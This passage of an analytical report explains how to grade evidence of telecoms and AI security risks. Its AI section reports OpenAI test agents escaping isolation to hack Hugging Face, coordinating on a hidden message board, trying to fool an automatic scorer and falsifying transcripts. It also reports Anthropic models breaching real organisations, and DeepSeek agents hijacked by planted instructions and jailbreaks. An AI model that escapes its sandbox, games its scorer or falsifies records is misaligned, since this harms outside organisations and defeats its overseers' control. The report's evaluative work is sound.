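The scale puts seven of the ten risks in the top band, so it does little to help an official choose among those seven. It does rate interference with a supplier the same as wiper attacks and sabotage, which makes it less prominent than the Huawei dispute would suggest. The list also matches recent events more closely than the 2019 list does. A wiper attack had brought down Ukraine's largest mobile operator five months before Scheidt spoke.

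### What British inspectors found in Huawei's code

Britain tried to determine whether Huawei's equipment was secure by inspecting it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) was a Huawei-owned laboratory in England whose staff examined products used in British networks. An oversight board led by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on its work each year. Because Huawei owned the laboratory, Ernst & Young audited whether it could operate independently of the company's headquarters and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

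The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, the instructions its programmers write. But a base station runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a build process produces from source code. Inspecting the source is useful only if the binary in the network was built from it. The obvious check is to rebuild the source and compare the result with the installed file. This requires a repeatable build, in which the same source always produces the same binary.

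Huawei could not reliably provide this. According to Capacity Media, the NCSC wanted repeatable builds for every product in British networks, so that the centre could routinely match the installed binary to the source code it held. Data Center Dynamics reported that the centre had found faults in how Huawei built and programmed four products. Huawei had corrected one of them, but operators had not yet installed the corrected version. Until the work was finished, inspectors could find no faults in the source code and still not know whether a base station was running it.

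The inspectors also found that Huawei did not have enough control over security-critical software from other companies in several of its products. Some of this software was due to lose long-term support in 2020, after which its makers might not fix newly discovered flaws.

In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers the year to 2018, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded overall that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently mitigated all the risks from Huawei's involvement in critical networks. A year later, it gave the same limited assurance that the risks could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term.

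Limited assurance meant that the board would not vouch for the equipment, not that the inspectors had caught Huawei planting a backdoor. The law firm Skadden (2019) noted that the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the faults. When the 2020 report appeared, IT World Canada pointed out that the board had not addressed whether Beijing could put pressure on the company.

In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019), Huawei said it took the concerns about its engineering seriously and described a programme to improve its software, with an initial budget of $2 billion. Two years later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) recorded considerable progress on matching binaries to source code and on replacing an outdated component, but saw no overall improvement during 2020 towards the engineering quality the NCSC expected.

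These reports are good evidence for scenario 3, in which spies exploit poor products. They are also indirect evidence for scenario 5 because, as the EU's assessment noted, sloppy development makes it easier to insert a backdoor and harder to find one. But the centre inspected only Huawei, so its reports cannot show whether Nokia's or Ericsson's code was any better.

### Salt Typhoon

The best-documented telecoms intrusions of recent years are those of Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. In December 2024 a White House official, Anne Neuberger, raised the count of affected American telecoms companies to nine, according to Fortune (2024). The hackers took customers' call records and accessed the private communications of "a limited number of individuals". They also reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, and targeted the communications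 of Donald Trump and JD Vance, according to Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026).

The FBI gave larger figures in August 2025. Its assistant director Brett Leatherman said that the group had compromised at least 200 American companies and that the campaign was continuing, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Salt Typhoon Expands Its Reach* (2025). DiMolfetta adds in *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* that the FBI had told at least 600 organisations that the hackers were interested in their systems.

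The count of nine covers only American telecoms companies, the count of 200 includes American companies of other kinds, and the count of 600 covers organisations that interested the hackers but were not necessarily breached. Nine is therefore the relevant American number for a comparison about telecoms networks, and CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* still used it in November 2026.

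The fullest public account of how the hackers got in is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory co-signed by agencies from a dozen other countries. It dates the operations to at least 2021. The hackers had considerable success with publicly known flaws that operators could have fixed. The agencies had not seen them use a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix yet exists. The five flaws the agencies told defenders to prioritise were in products from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Ivanti, all American companies. One of the Cisco flaws dates from 2018.

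Once inside a router, the hackers changed its settings to let themselves back in. They added their own addresses to its list of permitted connections, opened extra ports for remote access, and created tunnels that carried data out among normal traffic. On some devices they turned on mirroring, a standard function that copies passing traffic to another destination. They also used trusted links between providers to move from one company's network into another's.

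A report that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, commissioned in June 2022 had warned of such weaknesses. It found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecoms networks and said attackers could get into them from anywhere in the world, according to CNA. CISA withheld the report for four years. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, argues that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. Earlier publication might have helped, but the group had been operating somewhere in the world since at least the year before the report.

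### Kyivstar, SK Telecom and Volt Typhoon

The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, caused a loss of availability. On 12 December 2023 hackers cut off service to about 24 million customers, in many cases for days. They wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters in January 2024 that the attackers had been in Kyivstar's systems since at least May 2023. He believed they were Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. Investigators had not yet established how the group got in, but Vitiuk mentioned phishing and help from an insider as possibilities.

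In April 2025, SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, found that intruders had copied information that identifies customers' SIM cards. Government investigators reported that July that they had found malware on 28 servers. The first known infection dated from August 2021, so the malware had gone unnoticed for more than three and a half years. The intruders had started from a management server that was connected to the internet and stored passwords for other machines unencrypted. The country's privacy regulator later counted about 23 million affected customers and fined the company about 135 billion won. The data theft is a documented harm. The SIM cloning that customers feared would be a further harm and needs separate evidence.

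The largest case disclosed in 2026 extends well beyond telecoms. On 28 October Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American operator Lumen, described a covert network used by Volt Typhoon, another hacking group linked to China. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group used it to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) lists telecoms providers, water and energy organisations, defence contractors and universities among the victims, but does not say how many are telecoms companies.

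The researchers call the network Silent Train and say the group has used it for about three years. The attackers send their traffic through rented servers outside the US and then through a chain of hacked home routers and similar devices. Sessions average about four hours, after which the attackers remove their tools from the relays. They can build a new chain in less than two minutes. Unlike Salt Typhoon as the agencies described it in 2025, this group used at least four zero-days in software that organisations use to manage their networks and computers.

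Lumen believes that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. That disruption is still a projection, although the intrusions are documented. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, also warned against treating the observations as a complete count of the group's activity. Lumen has useful visibility as a large operator, but it sells network services and was a Salt Typhoon target, so an official count would be better evidence.

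### Did the exclusions address the routes that attackers used?

Critics of the Huawei bans can argue from this record that governments excluded suppliers mainly because of what a foreign state could make those suppliers do, while most recorded intrusions came by other routes.

The first half is largely right. Australia based its 2018 decision on suppliers' exposure to directions from a foreign government. Scheidt's account of the EU's policy stresses suppliers' legal obligations and corporate governance. In 2023 the Commission concluded that Huawei and ZTE posed "materially higher risks" than other 5G suppliers. Britain fits less well, because it had years of evidence of poor engineering and gave American sanctions as the reason for its 2020 ban.

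The second half also holds for the four cases described here. Salt Typhoon exploited flaws in American products, SK Telecom's intruders found passwords on a badly protected server, and Volt Typhoon got in through hacked routers and zero-days. It is uncertain how the attackers got into Kyivstar. No investigator has publicly reported, in any of the four cases, that an equipment supplier let the attackers in on a government's orders. Four cases are a small sample, and it includes only attacks that someone detected and made public.

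The best evidence on the other side concerns Chinese carriers rather than equipment makers. Between 2019 and 2022, the US telecoms regulator refused or revoked authorisations for China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Defense One reports that a House investigation in August 2026 found that all three still had equipment and network connections in the US. Investigators examined routing data from four days in September 2024, when the Salt Typhoon hacks were becoming public. They found that China Mobile's international network appeared at least 192 times on routes to servers that CISA had linked to the hackers. The network helped keep those servers reachable by carrying this traffic.

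The House committee said this evidence did not definitively link China Mobile to Salt Typhoon, and it did not accuse the American subsidiary's staff of knowing about the campaign. A large carrier handles traffic for many customers whose business it doesn't know. The investigators also counted nearly 109,000 incidents between January 2018 and May 2025 in which networks linked to China or Hong Kong claimed American internet addresses without authorisation. Such a claim can divert traffic through the network that makes it, but the committee accepted that some were mistakes or the result of poor management. Networks controlled by China Mobile accounted for only about 4 per cent of all the incidents.

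Supporters of exclusion have a case when they reply that a lack of public proof is weak evidence of safety. Even for Salt Typhoon, which many governments have investigated, the agencies call the hackers' first point of entry "a critical information gap". The EU warned that a supplier with access to a network could reroute traffic and bypass the audit systems in ways an operator would struggle to notice. Governments also keep evidence secret, as CISA did with its 2022 report. And the largest American carriers had mostly avoided Huawei, so intrusions into their networks are poor evidence of what happens in a network full of its equipment.

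How much weight to give the lack of public cases depends on how likely such spying is to become public. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has used a supplier's access to spy on a Western network in the past ten years. If such spying had a 30 per cent chance of becoming public, finding no public case lowers the estimate to (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15 per cent. If it had a 90 per cent chance, the estimate falls to about 2 per cent. These percentages are invented to illustrate the two sides' disagreement over how likely such spying is to become public.

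The chance of discovery was probably higher for Huawei than for most suppliers, because British inspectors read its code for years and the American government, which was urging its allies to ban the company, had a strong motive to publish proof. Secrecy can explain why we lack evidence of a backdoor, but it is not evidence that one exists. In the example, the estimate never rises above the original 20 per cent. An argument from secrecy would justify suspecting Cisco or Ericsson too, since a secret backdoor in their products would be just as hard to find.

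The record is least informative about sabotage. A state that could order a supplier to shut down another country's network would probably save that power for a war, because using it early would lead other customers to remove the equipment. We would therefore expect years without such an attack whether or not the power exists. Excluding a supplier to prevent wartime sabotage can be reasonable even though it would have done little to stop Salt Typhoon.

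### Is nationality a good measure of trust?

In a 2019 statement, Huawei called for governments and industry to agree on higher common standards for testing security instead of judging suppliers by where they are headquartered. Salt Typhoon supports part of Huawei's objection to judging suppliers by nationality, because the hackers got in through American products. The EU assessment supports it too. Much of the manufacturing and technical support for network equipment takes place outside the EU, so a European brand does not guarantee a European supply chain.

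Common standards would not remove the concern that a foreign government could give a supplier orders, however. Britain's technical inspection of Huawei was unusually thorough, yet it provided only limited assurance. A supplier with repeatable builds might do much better, but an operator can't learn from a test today what a government will demand of the supplier in five years. Good past conduct gives only modest reassurance if the law leaves the company unable to refuse. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, though Beijing denies that it compels them to take part in illegal espionage.

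Much of the dispute arises because people treat a supplier's nationality as a proxy for government control. A government's power over a supplier is easier to judge from who approves changes to the network, who holds the passwords, and who keeps the records. The House Select Committee on China took sworn testimony on such matters, and its *Stranger Pings* (2026) concluded that the three carriers' American subsidiaries were not truly independent of their parents in China and Hong Kong.

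According to Defense One, staff in Shanghai, Hong Kong or Beijing handled requests for connections between China Telecom's American and overseas networks. The American subsidiary kept no traffic records of its own, so its employees could not tell whether the parent had changed routes involving equipment in the US. A compliance official at China Unicom's American subsidiary said the subsidiary could guarantee that it would follow American law, but not that its parent would. These accounts are much better evidence of foreign control than the address of a headquarters. But they concern state-owned carriers and do not settle how far Beijing controls an equipment maker such as Huawei.

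Huawei is right that an assessor can't infer anything about a product's quality from the supplier's nationality. But nationality roughly indicates which government could give the supplier orders, and that is reason enough to look more closely at how the company is run. The assessor should record product quality and foreign control separately, since a network can be secure against one risk and exposed to the other.

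### A telecoms evidence file

The file below sorts the main items by class of evidence. Volt Typhoon appears twice because its intrusions have happened, but the disruption Lumen fears has not.

| Class | Item | Route or mechanism | Period | Harm or finding | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented harm | Salt Typhoon (NSA, CISA and FBI; Fortune) | Known flaws in American-made network products | At least 2021 to at least August 2025 | Nine US telecoms companies; call records and some private communications | First point of entry often unknown |
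| Documented harm | Kyivstar (Vitiuk, speaking to Reuters) | Unknown; phishing or an insider possible | At least May to December 2023 | About 24 million customers lose service | Entry route |
| Documented harm | SK Telecom (South Korean investigators) | Management server holding unencrypted passwords | August 2021 to April 2025 | SIM data of about 23 million customers | Later misuse of the data |
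| Documented harm | Volt Typhoon's Silent Train (The Vanguard USA) | Hacked routers and at least four zero-days | About three years | Hundreds of victims in several sectors | Number of telecoms victims |
| Recorded events, intent unproven | Unauthorised claims to US internet addresses (Defense One) | Networks linked to China or Hong Kong | January 2018 to May 2025 | Nearly 109,000 incidents | How many were mistakes |
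| Demonstrated weakness | Huawei's software (HCSEC Oversight Board) | Poor engineering; source code not matched to installed software | Reports of 2018 to 2021 | Limited assurance | No equivalent inspection of rivals |
| Projected harm | A state orders a supplier to spy or sabotage (EU; Scheidt) | Legal or political pressure on the supplier | No period stated | Scenario 5 in 2019; rated high in 2024 | No probability |
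| Projected harm | Volt Typhoon disrupts infrastructure (The Vanguard USA) | Access gained through earlier intrusions | No period stated | Loss of essential services | Whether and when China would act |

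## Collect the AI evidence and grade it

Much of the AI evidence comes from the companies that build the models, whereas most of the telecoms evidence came from governments, inspectors and victims. Those companies decide what to disclose and have products to sell, so an assessor has to record who established each claim and how. The assessor also has to record whether the claim concerns documented harm, a demonstrated capability or a projection.

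### A grading scheme

The table sets out five grades, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Grade | What qualifies | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent report | A victim, regulator, police force or outside investigator examined the records of a real incident | Who set the scope, who could edit the report and which records the investigators saw |
| Government evaluation | A public body tested a model and published the results | Which version it tested, in what setting, and whether the government wanted a particular answer |
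| Controlled experiment | Researchers changed one condition and held the others steady | How large the sample was, who paid, and whether anyone has repeated it |
| Developer's statement | A company described its own model or incident | Whether the claim helps or hurts the company |
| Official claim without published support | A politician or agency asserted something and released no evidence | Whether anyone with direct knowledge has confirmed it |

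The order is only a guide. A large experiment that several teams have repeated would be better evidence than a government's test of a model nobody uses any more. The grade also doesn't depend on how serious the claim is, since an independent report can establish beyond doubt that an incident was minor.

Each claim needs its own grade, because a single incident usually produces several. For example, a bank can show from its logs that someone copied 25,000 customers' records, but it may not be able to tell from them whether an AI agent found the way in.

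A developer's statement deserves more trust when it damages the developer. A company gains little by inventing a break-in by its own model, so an admission is fairly good evidence that the break-in happened. If the company adds that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in, that claim needs outside confirmation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had cut the agents off from the internet and, in most cases, from each other, but had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.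 Some of them copied private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the company connected the intrusion to its agents the next day. One of its teams had seen agents using a makeshift message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such warning signs.

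OpenAI describes the damage as full control of one server in its main text, but as administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in its timeline. Both may be accurate, but they would lead to different impact scores. Hugging Face's post-mortem is the natural check, since the company can inspect its own machines. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be finding out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

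The best evidence on the agents' conduct is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI agents, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Those 700 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

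The two reports differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If agents are only looking for answers, a company can make the behaviour less likely by keeping answers off the internet. If they are trying to fool the scorer, any difficult test with an automatic scorer could produce the same behaviour.

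The investigation was not fully independent. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators had what they call "often-unreliable AI agents" do much of the reading because the transcripts were so long. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. Wijk and colleagues admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about wording, but they stand by their conclusions.

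A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was also posted, blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted the investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that American air-crash investigators have. That would be better, but even this limited report gave the public a second interpretation of the raw transcripts.

Only part of the evidence earns the highest grade. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outsiders to look only at the days around the attack. OpenAI's statements are the only evidence for the agents' first escapes in May and June and their takeover of one of its research clusters by 19 July. The same is true of its claim in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident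 as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not check that report or see it before publication.

We also can't infer from the incident how often agents would do this in ordinary work. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A customer's agent with solvable tasks and working safeguards works under very different conditions. But the incident does establish that AI agents have broken into an outside company when no human told them to, which was still a projection in 2025.

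### Three organisations that Anthropic's models entered, and an Australian health portal

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found six in which the models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

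In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised an application belonging to the organisation, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

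Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but it and its testing contractor had mistakenly left the connection open. The models therefore did not escape in the sense that OpenAI's did. The main vulnerability was the contractor's test environment, and a proper check of the connection would have fixed it.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate comes from tests in which Anthropic had asked the model to break into something, so it would be wrong to use it as the chance that a Claude agent attacks someone in ordinary use, such as when a customer asks for a spreadsheet. Reviewers may also have missed cases, which would make the count too low.

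The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. We know about them only because a developer kept transcripts and searched them. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on rented computers will not publish such a review, so public records probably undercount these intrusions more than those that use models hosted by developers.

The break-ins themselves rank high among developers' statements, because they embarrass the company.

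Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents deserves more caution. The company calls them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and notes that its newest model was the one that stopped. Three models on three different tasks are too few to show a trend, as Anthropic accepts. When it published its account, it was still discussing an outside review with METR. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its incident monitor as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but the entry is a machine-written summary and does not add a second investigation.

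In September 2026, Australian officials disclosed that OpenAI agents had entered a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June, according to The Business Times' *South Korea investigates possible use of AI in hacks on its banks* (2026). The entry is documented because the government that owns the portal reported it. The harm is much less clear. Medicare covers most Australians, but no one has published how many people's records the agents saw. Until someone does, an assessor should enter the impact as unknown.

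METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst of them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies, so the famous cases are probably not a representative sample.

### Hackers who used AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used AI in an espionage campaign. An assessor should grade this as a developer's statement unless a victim or an outside investigator confirms it.

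The evidence of harm is much stronger for the South Korean bank breaches of autumn 2026. The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks* reports that they came to light at Shinhan Bank on 30 September. The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026) reports that by 14 October the regulator had counted 16 affected financial firms and about 100,000 exposed records, including names and resident registration numbers. The regulator had found no evidence that the attackers took account or card numbers.

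Early counts were unreliable. KB Kookmin Bank first reported 119 affected customers and staff, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange* later gave the number as 2,210. The same article reports new breaches in late October, including the loss of 38,490 customers' data at Daishin Securities. Nobody has yet shown that the same attackers carried out both the first and the later attacks.

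The evidence that the attacker used AI comes mainly from CrowdStrike, an American security firm. It found that the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool that automatically probes computer systems for weaknesses, and ran it mainly on a DeepSeek model. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) reports that the attacker also used a model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, and the American model Grok 4.6. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but it examined traces of the attacker's activity, and a South Korean official separately called the use of ARTEX "highly likely".

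CrowdStrike's evidence about who did it is weaker. In one session the attacker asked for help with a CV, giving an age of 26, a university in southern China and a home town, after first entering a birth date that implied an age of 19. The details could be the attacker's, someone else's or invented. Investigators found the same internet address at the first seven firms, which suggests one attacker, but the police warn that an address does not reveal where its user is. Most of the 28 addresses they had identified served to hide the attacker's tracks.

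Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reported that the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks. Lee Kwang-hyung, in *AI is knocking on banks' doors*, wrote that AI's role at each institution still needed investigation, and that people had chosen to commit the crimes. The case therefore belongs in a different row from Hugging Face, the one for AI used as an attacker's tool.

It is also hard to say what would have happened without AI. The regulator inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130, or 23 per cent, including missing security updates. The attacker avoided the banks' core systems and targeted weaker ones, such as sales support platforms. A hacker without AI might have managed that. AI may have added speed by letting one person attack many firms within days. The banks were slow by comparison, with Shinhan taking more than 15 hours to detect its breach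 and KB Kookmin nearly 68, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*.

In a separate South Korean case, police arrested seven people whom they accuse of hacking about 90 organisations, stealing 8.2 million records and trying to extort money from 38 of the victims. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* dates the attacks from September 2025 to October 2026, but says the alleged ringleader began to use AI extensively only in August 2026, apparently 11 months after the thefts began. An assessor who counts all 8.2 million records as harm from AI will overstate that harm, perhaps by a lot.

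Other reports need a better source before they go in the file. Juno News' *AI cyberattacks target banks worldwide* describes a China-linked group that used AI tools against more than 200 organisations, including telecoms companies, in the 11 days from 17 October and got into at least nine. It attributes this to unnamed security researchers. The claim is specific enough to check and would matter a good deal to a telecoms operator, so it belongs on a follow-up list.

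You can also record the same incident twice under different names. In its joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee calls the bank breaches an early warning about Chinese models. It cites public reports that the attacker used a DeepSeek model, so it repeats that claim without confirming it.

### What government tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, ran the most quoted government test of Chinese models. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The claim that DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

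The experimenters gave agents a user's task and planted instructions meant to divert them from it. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The figure of 12 is an average comparing DeepSeek's most secure model with American frontier models, given without the underlying rates.

CAISI did report rates for a second test, which used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model's safeguards fail to block it. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, and the American models with 8 per cent. That ratio is also about 12, so the two results are easy to confuse. The user is the attacker in the jailbreak test but the victim in the hijacking test, so the hijacking result matters more to a company giving an agent access to its customers' accounts.

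Both results show a weakness that any attacker could exploit, but they don't show that DeepSeek put it there on purpose or that Beijing ordered it, just as faults in Huawei's code did not prove sabotage. The test is also more than a year old, and DeepSeek has released several models since. It had a political purpose too, as the White House had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and the commerce secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to want another country to repeat the test, and the numbers are specific enough to make this possible.

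NIST has since looked at other Chinese models, and the House committee reports that NIST called a Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. The committee adds that an unnamed American developer judged the model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. That comparison gets a lower grade than NIST's government evaluation because it comes from a competitor of Zhipu's.

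Britain's AI Security Institute runs tests closer to a real intrusion, putting models into simulated computer networks and recording how often they complete an attack. The completion rate is evidence of a demonstrated capability, but it doesn't measure how often anyone attacks a real network.

Such tests depend on access to the models. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, so the British institute lost its access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. A gap in the British results after that date would be a result of export policy and not evidence about the models.

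### Booz Allen's trial of coding models

In May 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested whether coding models write worse software for the American government. It ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, varying who the user appeared to be. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes the results, which are more mixed than the headline finding suggests.

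| Model | Developer's country | Code for a US government user | Refusals on politically sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | China | About 130 per cent more flaws | 54 per cent |
| MiniMax M2.5 | China | More flaws, by a smaller margin | 80 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | More flaws, by a smaller margin | 8 per cent |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | No such increase; fewest flaws of all five overall | 32 per cent |
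| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | Fewer flaws | 2 per cent |

Three of the four Chinese models did worse when the user seemed to work for the US government. Booz Allen suggests that the training data and the methods used to steer the models' answers may be responsible. Deliberate sabotage would look the same, but the firm says its evidence does not show deliberate insertion or backdoors. The 130 per cent rise also measures only the number of flaws, and a few serious flaws can matter more than many trivial ones.

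Kimi, a Chinese model, had the lowest overall flaw score of the five, below the American model. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge models by nationality, because a buyer who followed only the trial's security results would choose Kimi. The buyer might still reject it because it refused a third of the politically sensitive tasks, or because of who could give its developer orders, but those reasons are separate from the flaw score.

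Booz Allen recommends that the government block Chinese models by default in federal systems and critical infrastructure. It also sells AI evaluation and technology services to the government, and would probably gain from such a policy. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and a company that wanted only to frighten its customers could have played down Kimi. But the numbers come from a single experiment, which Booz Allen itself calls a snapshot, and a laboratory with no commercial interest in the result should repeat it before anyone treats the 130 per cent figure as settled.

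### A trial that found no significant effect

A randomised trial in 2026 found that giving laboratory novices help from mid-2025 AI models had no significant effect on its main measure. The trial tested part of a warning officials often give, that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons.

A trial can miss a real effect if few participants succeed in either group. An assessor therefore needs to know how many succeeded in each group, as well as whether the difference was statistically significant.

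The trial is some evidence against claims that the models of 2025 gave beginners a large advantage in the laboratory. It does not show that AI gives no help, and it doesn't cover trained scientists or the models of late 2026. An assessor who keeps CAISI's test of DeepSeek should not drop the trial for being out of date, because both used models of about the same age.

### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

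On 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. After *The Economist* quoted Warner, people on social media described his claim as a confirmed breach of the NSA.

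The government ran the test on its own systems. An unnamed US official said that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026). Warner's words implied that it had exploited them. The NSA declined to comment. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no agency had publicly confirmed the claim.

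Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, warned against reading the quotation literally and said the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) made a similar point for security managers. More than 100 security specialists also wrote to the government, asking it to lift its restrictions on Anthropic. They said the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good", though their request gave them a reason to play down the danger.

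Warner had a reason to exaggerate, since he was arguing for compulsory testing of new models, but he is also well placed to hear such things, and he named his source. A reasonable assessor might record that Mythos quickly found flaws in some classified systems, which two officials support in some form. The assessor might leave out "almost all" and "broke into" until the government publishes how many systems it tested and what access the testers started with.

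The day after the hearing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators complain that the order cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. The secrecy may have been justified, but an outside assessor can give even such a drastic order little weight as evidence of danger.

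### The AI evidence file

The evidence of documented harm has changed most since 2025. At the end of that year, the main example was Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign, which depended on one company's word. By November 2026, agents had broken into outside organisations without a human attacker, with a government portal among the targets, and regulators and police had investigated thefts. Tests have advanced too, but they mostly show greater ability of a kind that people had already measured.

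Some of the growth in recorded incidents comes from people looking harder. Anthropic found its three incidents, the earliest from April, only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. An assessor should not assume that actual incidents have risen as much as recorded ones.

The file uses the same columns as the telecoms one, with the grade added.

| Class | Item | Route or mechanism | Period | Harm or finding | Grade | Main gap |
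|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented harm | Hugging Face (Wijk and colleagues; OpenAI) | Agents under test, with no human directing the attack | July 2026 | Code run on dozens of servers; limited private data taken | Independent report on the agents' conduct; developer's statement on the rest | How often agents would do this in ordinary use |
| Documented harm | Three organisations (Anthropic) | Agents under test, with an internet connection left open by mistake | April to July 2026 | Credentials and several hundred rows of data; malicious package on 15 systems | Developer's statement | Outside review |
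| Documented harm | Medicare portal (The Business Times) | OpenAI agents | June 2026 | Unauthorised entry | Independent report, with little detail | What the agents saw |
| Documented harm | South Korean financial firms (The Korea Times; Lee Hyo-jin) | Attacker with an AI-driven tool | From late September 2026 | 16 firms and about 100,000 records by 14 October | Independent report on the thefts; security firm's finding on the tool | What AI contributed at each firm |
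| Documented harm | Extortion of South Korean organisations (Korea JoongAng Daily) | Hackers who came to rely on generative AI | September 2025 to October 2026 | About 90 organisations; 8.2 million records | Independent report (police) | Share of the harm due to AI |
| Documented harm | Espionage campaign (Anthropic) | Hackers using AI | Reported November 2025 | Espionage | Developer's statement | Outside confirmation |
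| Demonstrated weakness | DeepSeek agents (NIST) | Planted instructions divert the agent | 2025 | 12 times likelier to follow them than US models | Government evaluation | Newer models; underlying rates |
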